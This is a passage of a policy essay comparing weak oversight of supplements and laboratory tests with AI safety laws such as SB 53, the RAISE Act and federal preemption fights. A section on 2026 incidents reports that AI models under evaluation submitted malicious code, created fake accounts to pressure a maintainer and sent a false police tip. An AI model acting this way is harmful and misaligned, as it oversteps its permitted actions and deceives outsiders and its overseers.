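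The ten-year average also hides the improvement from the 2006 law that required companies to report. According to Long, companies sent about 3,070 mandatory reports a year in 2012 and 2013. Geller estimates about 26,800 visits a year for the same period, so there were at least 11 reports per 100 visits.

Companies have to report only serious events, and the 3,070 reports a year exceed Geller's estimate of 2,154 hospital admissions. That doesn't show that reporting is complete, because the two counts may cover different patients. A company may report a patient whose emergency doctor never suspected the supplement, or one who was admitted without going through an emergency department, so the overlap could be large or almost zero. Comparing reports with emergency visits supports the view that the FDA misses most of those visits, but it is much weaker evidence of how many serious injuries the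 FDA misses, and no evidence of which products cause them.

Later totals are just as hard to interpret. Food Safety Magazine's *U.S. Physicians Urge Regulatory Reform of FDA Dietary Supplement Oversight* (2026) gives 79,071 reports for 2004 to 2021. If the FDA counted the same way throughout, there were about 8,000 reports a year from 2014 to 2021, five times the earlier rate. More injuries, more users or better reporting could each explain the rise.

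How long harms go unseen matters as well as how many. The reformulated OxyElite Pro, the fat burner behind the Hawaii hepatitis outbreak, began making people ill in May 2013. Relias Media's *The Drawbacks of Retrospective Dietary Supplement Monitoring* notes that the FDA took four months to learn of the problem. Investigators eventually linked 97 cases to the product, including 47 hospital admissions, three liver transplants and one death. The outbreak came to light because liver specialists in Honolulu saw several patients with the same unexplained illness and told the state. If the same patients had been spread over fifty states, each specialist might have seen only one, which would not have shown a pattern.

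### The FDA's twenty problem tests

In November 2015 the FDA published its main evidence against laboratory-developed tests, 20 case studies of tests that had harmed patients or might have. Several concerned screening for ovarian cancer. The FDA later wrote that women without symptoms had major surgery before it became clear that such tests did not work.

The Association for Molecular Pathology replied for the laboratories within a month, in *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015). The association, which later sued over the 2024 rule, conceded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from a few of the 20 tests. It agreed that OvaSure, one of the ovarian cancer tests, lacked validity, but argued that a stronger CLIA program would have stopped it. It blamed most of the other cases on laboratory errors that CLIA already covers or on doctors who misread a result.

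Some of its objections were good. Another ovarian test on the list, OvaCheck, had never gone on sale in the United States because other scientists found flaws in the underlying research. The trade group also said that the FDA had treated one component of Oncotype DX, a widely used breast cancer test, as a separate product. One reporter led her coverage with the charge that the FDA had fabricated examples, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Trade group's dispute with FDA highlights need to watch for report revisions*.

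Its treatment of Lyme disease is much weaker. The FDA had mentioned eight false positives from a laboratory method that had produced 50,000 to 70,000 results. The association divided eight by 50,000 and concluded that only 0.016 percent of the results were false positives. That would follow only if someone had checked all the results, but eight was just the number of errors that had come to light. In the same passage, the association wrote that false positives are common in Lyme tests, including those the FDA has cleared.

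Some representatives made a similar argument at a congressional hearing that month, criticizing the FDA for being able to detail only 20 tests that had caused harm, according to Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole*. The FDA probably could not have produced a fuller count, since laboratories did not have to list their tests or report failures to the agency.

### Theranos and prenatal screening

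Theranos sold blood tests through Walgreens pharmacies from 2013, promising results from a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes a CLIA inspection that year in which the inspector found only minor problems and never saw the room that held Theranos's own machines. In September 2015 a former laboratory employee complained to CMS, and Carreyrou's first article appeared a month later. Federal inspectors then found failures serious enough to endanger patients. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its machines. Arizona's attorney general later found that Theranos had voided or corrected about a tenth of the results it sold there.

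Regulators eventually caught Theranos under CLIA, after two years of sales and with a whistleblower's help. FDA review would have required evidence on each test before Theranos sold it, and the agency had cleared only one of the company's tests, for a herpes virus, by the time the company's problems became public. But Theranos was willing to mislead inspectors and might have tried to mislead the FDA too, so the case is better evidence of how long bad results can go unnoticed than of how honest laboratories behave.

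Prenatal screening is a better test of the regulatory system because the laboratories were not frauds. Their tests look for fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood and work well for Down syndrome. The laboratories then added tests for much rarer conditions. In January 2022 The New York Times reported that positive results for five of these were wrong about 85 percent of the time. When a condition is this rare, most positive results will be wrong even if the laboratory is competent.

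The FDA had not reviewed any of the tests. In April 2022 it warned that some women had ended pregnancies based on screening alone, without the follow-up test that could have confirmed or ruled out the condition. It could not say how many. These women would usually never learn if their result was wrong, so they would have no error to report.

### What the accuracy comparisons show

The best evidence that laboratories perform well comes from proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories. In 2018 Kim and colleagues compared results for three cancer genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, which help doctors choose a drug. Laboratories using their own tests and those using FDA-approved kits were both right more than 97 percent of the time. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) cites this study and two others as proof of a decade or more of excellent performance.

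The comparison is sound, and it is evidence against the idea that laboratory tests are generally shoddy. But it applies only to analytical validity. Drug trials had already established what a mutation in these genes meant for treatment. OvaSure could have passed the same kind of exercise. Laboratories may also take more care with samples they know an outside body will grade.

The association now accepts a good part of this criticism. In a letter to CMS in September 2026, it asked for rules that explicitly require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they offer, and argued that the existing statute allows such rules. That makes the association itself less likely to sue over the change. It would accept evidence ranging from clinical trials down to case histories. It describes the change as writing down what laboratory professionals already do, and the effect would depend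 largely on whether anyone checked their evidence before a test reached patients.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

An absence of complaints is strong evidence that a product is safe only if a dangerous product would probably have generated some. Suppose a supplement seriously injures 50 people in a year, and each injury has a 2 percent chance of reaching the FDA. The chance that the agency receives no reports is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so an absence of reports would be only slight evidence of safety. If half of all injuries reached the agency, the chance of receiving no reports would be less than one in a quadrillion, and an absence of reports would be excellent evidence of safety.

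A few injury reports do not help much without a count of users, because ten injuries among five hundred customers is a far higher rate than ten among a million. Even with both numbers, finding out whether the product caused the injuries requires comparing users with similar people who did not take it, as the controlled trials of ephedra did. The FDA has some injury reports for supplements but lacks good data on use, and it never regularly received either kind of information for laboratory tests.

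The exemptions contribute to this ignorance because they lift duties such as listing, injury reports and premarket studies. Defenders then point to the small number of known injuries, as the Association for Molecular Pathology did when it called the FDA's 20 tests a tiny fraction of the thousands in use. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat missing data as a sign of vast hidden harm. Geller's estimate of emergency visits from supplements is under 5 percent of the number researchers attribute to medicines, and nine out of ten patients with heart symptoms went home the same day. Known harm from both products is therefore a minimum, and nobody can say how much higher the true figure is.

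### What California requires AI companies to disclose

California has tried to avoid this problem for AI by making companies supply evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which developers design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks them. The legislature followed this approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier version of the bill a "light-touch approach".

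Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describe the main duties.

| What the developer must disclose | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers) | Reviewed at least yearly | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially changed frontier model | At or before release | The public |
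| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Usually every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | The Office of Emergency Services |

California's law already goes further than the rules for supplements or laboratory tests in one respect, because the reports on new models give the state something close to a product list. The law also protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. A lot can depend on one such employee, as it did at Theranos.

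Companies decide what their disclosures contain. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and asks developers only to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature requires large developers to describe their approach to national and international standards, but not to adopt any. Two companies' frameworks may therefore be hard to compare, much as the FDA could not compare the files that supplement makers kept on their claims.

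The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. It would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice about their medicines. For everyday harms like this, AI companies have no duty comparable to even the limited one that supplement sellers have had since 2007.

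The public will also see little of what the state receives. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public records laws and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. There are good reasons for this, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and companies may be more candid in private. But the first summary is not due until 2027, so after nearly a year nobody outside the government and the companies can say how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

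In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve others (2026) review SB 53 a year after it passed. They regard the law as a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. They also list basic questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. They want the state to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

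New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested in practice.

### How the incidents of 2026 became known

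Ziosi and colleagues say that risks from frontier models stopped being hypothetical during the year. Models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The public has mostly learned of such behavior from the organizations running the models.

In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with some safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October. That month Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case a model sent a false tip to a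 Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned what had happened only about two months later. Fortune reported that they called the delay "unacceptable".

SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report either the malicious code or the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and the models misled outsiders, while the law's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer. Both cases became public because an organization went back through its records and chose to publish what it found.

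A supplement company hears about an injury only if a customer calls, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can record everything the model does. AI incidents may therefore go unseen because the developer has not searched its records, or because it has kept quiet about what it found, as Metabolife did about the complaints it received. Models that people download and run themselves are more like supplements, since their developers have no such record.

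A clean record is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's disclosures make it look worse than a competitor that has published nothing, though the competitor may have looked less hard. If California's first summary lists few or no incidents, readers won't know whether few occurred or developers failed to find them, as with an empty FDA file, because SB 53 requires developers to report the incidents they discover but sets no standard for how thoroughly they must search.

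## Why Congress did not restore oversight: industry growth, lobbying and divided interests

Congress could have ordered companies to give the FDA the missing information at any time. In 2022 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have required lists of both supplements and laboratory tests, but neither requirement became law. By then each exemption had many more defenders than when it began, and their reasons differed.

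### The campaign for DSHEA

The supplement industry organized in the early 1990s because it expected much stricter rules. In 1990 Congress required health claims on food to rest on "significant scientific agreement", and the FDA proposed the same standard for supplements. In 1992 the agency raided the clinic of Jonathan Wright, a doctor in Washington State who gave patients vitamin B12 injections. Twenty years later, the trade publication WholeFoods Magazine quoted an industry leader's description of armed officers coming through the front door. Cameras recorded the raid, and it made national news.

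Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, where many supplement companies are based, tried to limit the FDA's powers that year. His bill failed, but he persuaded Congress to delay the new labeling rules for supplements until the end of 1993. In April 1993 he introduced the bill that became DSHEA.

Health food stores did much of the campaigning. On a national "Blackout Day" they draped their shelves in black cloth, refused to sell supplements and urged customers to write to Congress. The industry also ran a television commercial in which, according to Sports Illustrated's *The FDA's Burden*, federal agents handcuffed the actor Mel Gibson for possessing vitamins. WholeFoods Magazine reports that Congress received more than 2.5 million letters, a figure from people who ran the campaign. Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of alternative medicine, mentions hundreds of thousands of letters and calls.

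Many of the writers believed that the FDA was about to ban their vitamins. At a Senate hearing in October 1993, one senator established that this rumor was false and that the industry had encouraged it. The rumor exaggerated real FDA efforts to regulate other supplements. A task force had proposed to regulate amino acids as drugs, and the agency had tried to remove some herbal oils from sale as unapproved food additives, but it had no plan to ban ordinary vitamins.

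At the same hearing, FDA officials predicted much of what followed. They said that a lack of injury reports did not show that supplements were safe, because nobody had to report injuries, and they named ephedra among the risky herbs. Twelve health and consumer organizations, including the American College of Physicians, objected through a single witness, but they had no customers who could lobby Congress for them.

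Industry leaders also lobbied in person. About 1,000 people attended a fundraiser at a trade convention in July 1994, and some pledged as much as $50,000. Gerald Kessler, a vitamin company owner (not FDA commissioner David Kessler), recalls negotiating key parts of the law with legislators. The House passed the bill on 7 October, in the last hours of the session. According to another company founder, Representative Bill Richardson had called the bill's main House opponent, Henry Waxman, at about four that morning and yelled at him to release it. President Clinton signed it on 25 October.

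### Sales and products since 1994

The new law protected a much smaller industry than today's. The figures below come from sources that use different counting methods, including an FDA official's speech (2019), an American Medical Association report (2020) and the annual market survey by the trade publisher Nutrition Business Journal (2026).

| Year | Annual US sales | Products on sale | Source |
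|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About $4 billion | About 4,000 | FDA |
| 2014 | Just under $37 billion | | Science-Based Medicine |
| 2017 | | As many as 90,000 | American Medical Association |
| 2019 | Over $40 billion | As many as 80,000 | FDA |
| 2025 | $74.15 billion | | Nutrition Business Journal |
| 2026 | | As many as 100,000 | American College of Physicians |

Sales in 2025 were about 18.5 times those of 1994. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled over the same period, so real sales grew eight- or ninefold. Even that may be an overestimate. The 1994 figures match those in DSHEA's opening findings, where Congress wrote that sales reached "at least" $4 billion, and later surveys may count products that the first estimate left out.

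DSHEA does not explain all of this growth. Ingredients Network (2026), a trade news site, reports that supplement sales in 2025 grew by 7.1 percent in the United States, but also by 8 percent in India and 9.8 percent in Latin America, where DSHEA does not apply. Aging populations and online shopping probably raised demand in many countries. The size of the growth matters more to the politics than its cause. A member of Congress who proposes stricter rules today has to consider a $74 billion industry and its many customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* reports that 57.6 percent of adults in a 2017–18 national survey had used a supplement in the previous month.

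### Product listing and a divided industry

The mildest proposal for reform has been product listing, which would let the FDA know what is on the market without gaining the power to decide what may be sold. Senator Richard Durbin, who had chaired the 2002 hearing on ephedra, introduced a bill in 2011 that would have made companies register each supplement. In April 2022 he introduced another with a Republican co-sponsor, Mike Braun of Indiana. It would have required companies to give the FDA each product's name, ingredients, label and claims, and the agency to put most of this in a public database.

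The industry split over a mandatory list of supplements. The Council for Responsible Nutrition accepts one and has run a voluntary list since 2017, but the Natural Products Association opposes it. Opponents argue that a company that secretly adds Viagra to its capsules will not list them, so a mandatory list would add costs for honest companies without stopping criminals.

They are right that criminals would not register. But a list would make any unregistered product illegal, so an inspector or online retailer could reject it without testing it.

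The two associations also answer to different members. The Council's large manufacturers already have lawyers and label records, and they gain if shoppers can tell their products from illegal ones. The Natural Products Association (2026) represents more than 10,000 retail, manufacturing, wholesale and distribution locations, many of which may see a list as paperwork or as a first step toward approval. The division gave reformers an ally, but legislators could not rely on the industry's consent.

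In June 2022 the Senate health committee added the supplement listing requirement to a bill renewing the fees companies pay to fund FDA reviews. The agency would have faced layoffs if Congress had not renewed the fees by the end of September, so sponsors of other measures hoped to pass theirs in the same bill. The House had already passed its own version without the listing requirement. Negotiators ran out of time, and in September Congress renewed the fees without most of the additions. The year-end spending law included some of them, such as new rules for cosmetics, but not the listing requirement.

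The 2022 bill failed even though Hatch had left the Senate in January 2019, so his influence cannot be the whole explanation. Many people had expected reform to become easier once he retired, and Science-Based Medicine had argued that change was unlikely while he stayed. The listing question may return in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms* (Stern, 2026) describes it as a potential point of contention. Durbin, the most persistent sponsor of listing, is retiring at the same time.

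### The physicians' proposal of 2026

In July 2026 the American College of Physicians asked Congress to require review and FDA approval before a supplement goes on sale, quality standards from an independent body, and a public database. It also wants the FDA to be able to order a recall without first giving the company the chance to do it voluntarily. The College was one of the twelve organizations that opposed DSHEA in 1993.

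Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul* reports that both trade groups rejected premarket approval. Daniel Fabricant, who heads the Natural Products Association and once ran the FDA's supplement division, said the industry was "more than adequately regulated". The Council for Responsible Nutrition said the worst abuses described in the College's paper, such as hidden drugs and unlawful disease claims, are already illegal, so the FDA needs money and enforcement instead of a new approval system. The council also repeated its support for a product registry.

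The Council is right that approval would not stop a seller who already breaks the law. But its argument does not address cases like ephedra, in which a company sells a lawful ingredient that nobody has tested. The College's argument is stronger there, but its proposal would be hard to carry out. At 1,000 existing products a year, the FDA would need about a century to review 100,000. Congress could start with the riskiest ingredients or exempt ordinary vitamins, though each exemption would leave more of the present system in place.

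The proposal also united two trade groups that disagree about listing. A smaller bill might keep them divided, but doctors who believe that supplements need evidence have little reason to ask only for a list.

### The VALID Act

For laboratory tests, Congress had a more developed alternative, the VALID Act. Representatives Diana DeGette, a Democrat, and Larry Bucshon, a Republican and former surgeon, released a first draft in December 2018. They introduced the bill in 2020 with Senators Michael Bennet and Richard Burr, and reintroduced it in 2021.

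The bill would have put manufacturers' kits and laboratories' own tests into one new legal category, separate from devices. It would have required FDA review for high-risk tests and exempted low-risk ones. For many tests in between, the FDA could have examined a laboratory's methods through one representative test and then let the laboratory introduce similar tests without separate reviews. Most tests already in use could have stayed on the market without review.

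The supporters had different reasons. Kit manufacturers wanted their laboratory competitors to face the same review. Cancer patients' groups and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit research organization, wanted more reliable test results. The large commercial laboratories took part in the negotiations and preferred a new law to an FDA rule under the device law. They could afford regulatory departments and stood to gain from settled rules.

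Academic medical centers could not spread the cost as easily. A university hospital may run hundreds of its own tests, some for only a few dozen patients a year, and change them often as research advances. Suppose an application costs $100,000 to prepare. A national laboratory that sells a test 200,000 times can recover this at 50 cents a test, while a hospital that runs its test 50 times a year would have to charge $400 more per test for five years and might reasonably drop the test instead. These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference in scale.

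University hospitals and the Association for Molecular Pathology urged Congress to update CLIA and leave the FDA out. Senator Rand Paul, a doctor, offered a rival bill that would have done much of this. The hospitals were persuasive partly because they were not obviously protecting profits. They are also large employers in many states, and legislators know their doctors.

The VALID Act was in the same Senate package as the supplement list, and both were dropped in negotiations in September 2022. Its supporters tried and failed to add it to the year-end spending law. Burr, who had pushed hardest for it in the Senate, then retired, and the FDA issued its own rule, which the laboratories defeated in court. By opposing a negotiated system, the academic centers risked getting a stricter one from the FDA, and they were under one for about ten months after May 2024.

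### States and the request for uniform rules

When Congress does not act, states sometimes do. Since April 2024, New York has banned selling anyone under 18 supplements that companies label or market for weight loss or muscle building. Supporters wanted to protect teenagers with eating disorders. The law does not cover ordinary vitamins.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition sued over New York's law but failed to get it blocked while the case went on. In March 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to step in. According to Nutrition Insight's *CRN unpacks how supplement industry can navigate US FDA modernization*, the Council argues that the law restricts safe, legal products because of the words on their labels rather than their ingredients. The complaint is odd, since the industry's own exemption depends on label wording, but it is also serious, because a state that restricts a product for what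 its maker says about it has to justify a limit on speech. New York could have listed dangerous ingredients instead, but it would have needed evidence about each one, which nobody is required to collect.

Sherman (2026) reports in *Supplement industry counsel talk regulatory patchworks, legal risks and free riders* that industry lawyers now complain of a patchwork of state rules. A national company prints one label and runs one website, so a single strict state can change what it does everywhere. Such a company may prefer a moderate federal rule to fifty different ones, particularly if the federal rule preempts state laws. The Council's request that the FDA use its new disclaimer policy to block private lawsuits follows the same logic. State action can thus lead companies to support federal regulation, though often as protection from the states.

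### Money, attachment and reliance

Lobbying money, a common explanation for these failures, helped protect the exemptions, but so did users' attachment to the products and the investments firms had made under the old rules. These causes should block different kinds of reform, so it is possible to tell them apart.

| Cause | Reforms it should block | Reforms it should tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying money | Any that costs the donors more than it brings them | Those that mainly burden their competitors |
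| User attachment | Those that would remove or restrict products people use | Listing, injury reports and better labels |
| Reliance by firms | Those that apply to existing products or established ways of working | Those that start with new products and allow time to adjust |

Users' attachment to supplements was probably decisive in 1994, although money helped create the fear behind their letters to Congress. Jonathan Emord, an industry lawyer, told WholeFoods Magazine that the bill would probably not have left committee without public support. The industry's spending was fairly small. Elliott Balbert, a former supplement executive, calculated that companies' publicly reported political contributions and payments to trade groups came to less than 0.1 percent of their revenue. He was urging companies to give more, so he had some reason to make the share look low, and his figure leaves out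 other kinds of influence. For example, Hatch's son was a lobbyist whose firm represented a former ephedra seller, according to Sports Illustrated, though the senator said his son did not lobby him or his staff.

Users' attachment to supplements does not explain why the product listing bill failed, because listing would not have removed any products from sale. Many users wrongly believe that the government already approves supplements, and they can hardly value an exemption they don't know exists. Listing would also have required little of firms that already kept their labels on file. The remaining explanations are organized opposition from part of the industry and the ordinary difficulty of passing a law. Most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the listing bill's failure is only weak evidence of the industry's power.

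Reliance on the existing arrangement explains more of the VALID Act's defeat. The sponsors had exempted most existing tests, which should have satisfied laboratories that only wanted to protect past investments. Academic centers still objected because they had built their staff and routines around changing tests whenever their doctors needed it, and the exemption did not protect that practice.

### The fight over state AI laws

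AI companies asked for preemption earlier than supplement companies did because states acted before Congress had passed any law on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

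Federal proposals then became more favorable to the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to block state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft and which they introduced in July, would still have displaced state laws on frontier AI. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Trahan's revised version in November set federal minimum standards of this kind, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That month California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

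A federal floor is worth less to a company than preemption because strict states can still go further. Some legislators also see little point in a federal law that does not limit the states. The change therefore makes the bill better for safety advocates but possibly harder to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

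### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and investors spent far more openly on elections than the supplement industry did in 1994, and on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that the money not go toward elections.

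AI committees spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to public tracker data reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than $21 million went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

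After that the industry's network retreated. It directed most of its general-election money to safe seats, and it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff.

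Democrats won nearly everywhere, so most Republicans lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, and the result should not be read as a public verdict on AI regulation. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a national poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Legislators may now judge the risk of opposing the industry differently, however. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to fear its money less and thinks a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass in early 2027. Hashim's publication favors regulation, and the president would still have to sign the bill.

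Both sides of the AI debate have money, unlike in 1993, when the industry could campaign through its stores and the health organizations had only a witness. But the safety side now depends partly on a company that the rules would govern.

### A bill that Anthropic drafted

That dependence became an issue in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and only above a threshold of harm taken from California's law. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Federal rules would replace state laws on disclosure,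 evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department. DSHEA uses the same arrangement for supplements. Anthropic's draft would have given the government better evidence than the FDA had on ephedra, because evaluators would already have examined the model. But the government would still have had to prove the danger while the model stayed in use.

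Safety advocates, normally the company's allies, objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, so companies might choose whoever asked the fewest questions. The draft bill would also require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one.

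Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied publicly within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislation and that the draft did not include everything it supported. He conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk threshold. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption section to leave states a clearer role, including over standards for evaluators.

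The worry about abuse had a basis. After the June export controls on two of its models, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz answers that in an emergency the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, and that it can already do this in a worse, improvised way. A statute could address much of both concerns by allowing a short emergency order followed quickly by a hearing.

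Cimino's defense of preemption was weaker. Cimino noted that federal law also displaces state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But in both fields, a company needs federal permission before it can operate a reactor or sell the device. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision shielding makers of high-risk devices from many state lawsuits depended on the FDA's detailed approval of the device. Anthropic's draft offered developers relief from some state laws without a comparable federal review. But the draft preserved state liability law, which the 2008 decision cut back.

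Legislators need technical help, and a law is not bad just because a company helped draft it. Anthropic's chief executive had written in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), that transparency laws were not enough. But even a company that wants regulation will tend to write the rules it finds easiest to comply with. A supplement maker could negotiate the text of DSHEA in 1994 with little organized scrutiny, whereas in 2026 critics had the leaked draft within days and obtained a promise to change it.

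### A billion users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users, several times the number of Americans who take supplements. If users' attachment protected vitamins from stricter regulation, it might protect chatbots even more. Many companies have also built products on the underlying models, so suddenly withdrawing one would disrupt people who never chose its developer.

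The supplement history suggests that this attachment would matter most if a rule threatened the tools people already use. Rules on testing the next model, reporting incidents or auditing a developer would not obviously do so. Reliance on any single model also fades quickly, because AI companies often replace their leading models within a year. Congress could therefore exempt every current model and soon have most use covered by the new rules. By contrast, a clause protecting existing laboratory tests shields much of the market for a long time, because a laboratory can run the same test for twenty years.

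Users of a product can also dislike the industry behind it. On the day the industry's candidate lost in South Carolina, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Supplement buyers in 1993 saw the government attacking small stores whose owners often knew them by name. Few people feel as attached to a trillion-dollar technology company.

Unlike the stores, AI companies can put a message in front of every user at once. Other technology companies have tried this with mixed results. In 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed long waits under a proposed limit on its cars, and the city shelved the limit. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress about a bill to force its sale. The calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none. Several members said the campaign had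 confirmed their concerns about the company's influence over its users.

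## Cases in which oversight was restored

Supplements and laboratory-developed tests kept their exemptions through decades of attempts to end them, but Congress has tightened the rules for other health products several times. A list of laws that passed can show what the successful attempts had in common and whether supplements and tests lacked it, but not how often such attempts succeed.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

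From 1938 to 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Even the safety rule followed a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid anti-infective drug made with a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It had tested the product for taste and color but not for safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress had been unable to pass earlier reform bills, but it passed the 1938 act within a year of the disaster.

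In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the historian John Swann recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959, mainly about drug prices. A former drug executive then remarked that some advertised products did not work at all. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have tightened the FDA's control over drug research, but drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not back it.

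Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, was refusing to clear thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness, because its maker had sent too little evidence of safety. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. The American press paid little attention until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

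About 17 American babies had defects tied to thalidomide, compared with 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide, so the existing FDA review had prevented most of the harm at home. The FDA did add some provisions because of the drug, since its maker had given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experiment. But Congress passed a bill that was already prepared, and its main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, came from Kefauver's hearings and would not have changed Kelsey's decision to withhold approval.

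### Medical devices, 1962 to 1976

In 1962, President Kennedy proposed controls on medical devices as well as drugs. Congress hurried to respond to thalidomide, so it passed the drug bill and promised to deal with devices the following year, but took 14 years to do so. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel in the early 1970s, recounts the delay in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

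During those years the FDA had to prove that a device was harmful after it went on sale, much as it does with supplements. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) gives the example of Relaxicisor, a weight-loss machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles. The FDA spent five years and about half a million dollars getting it off the market. A government panel searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. Most of those deaths involved heart valves.

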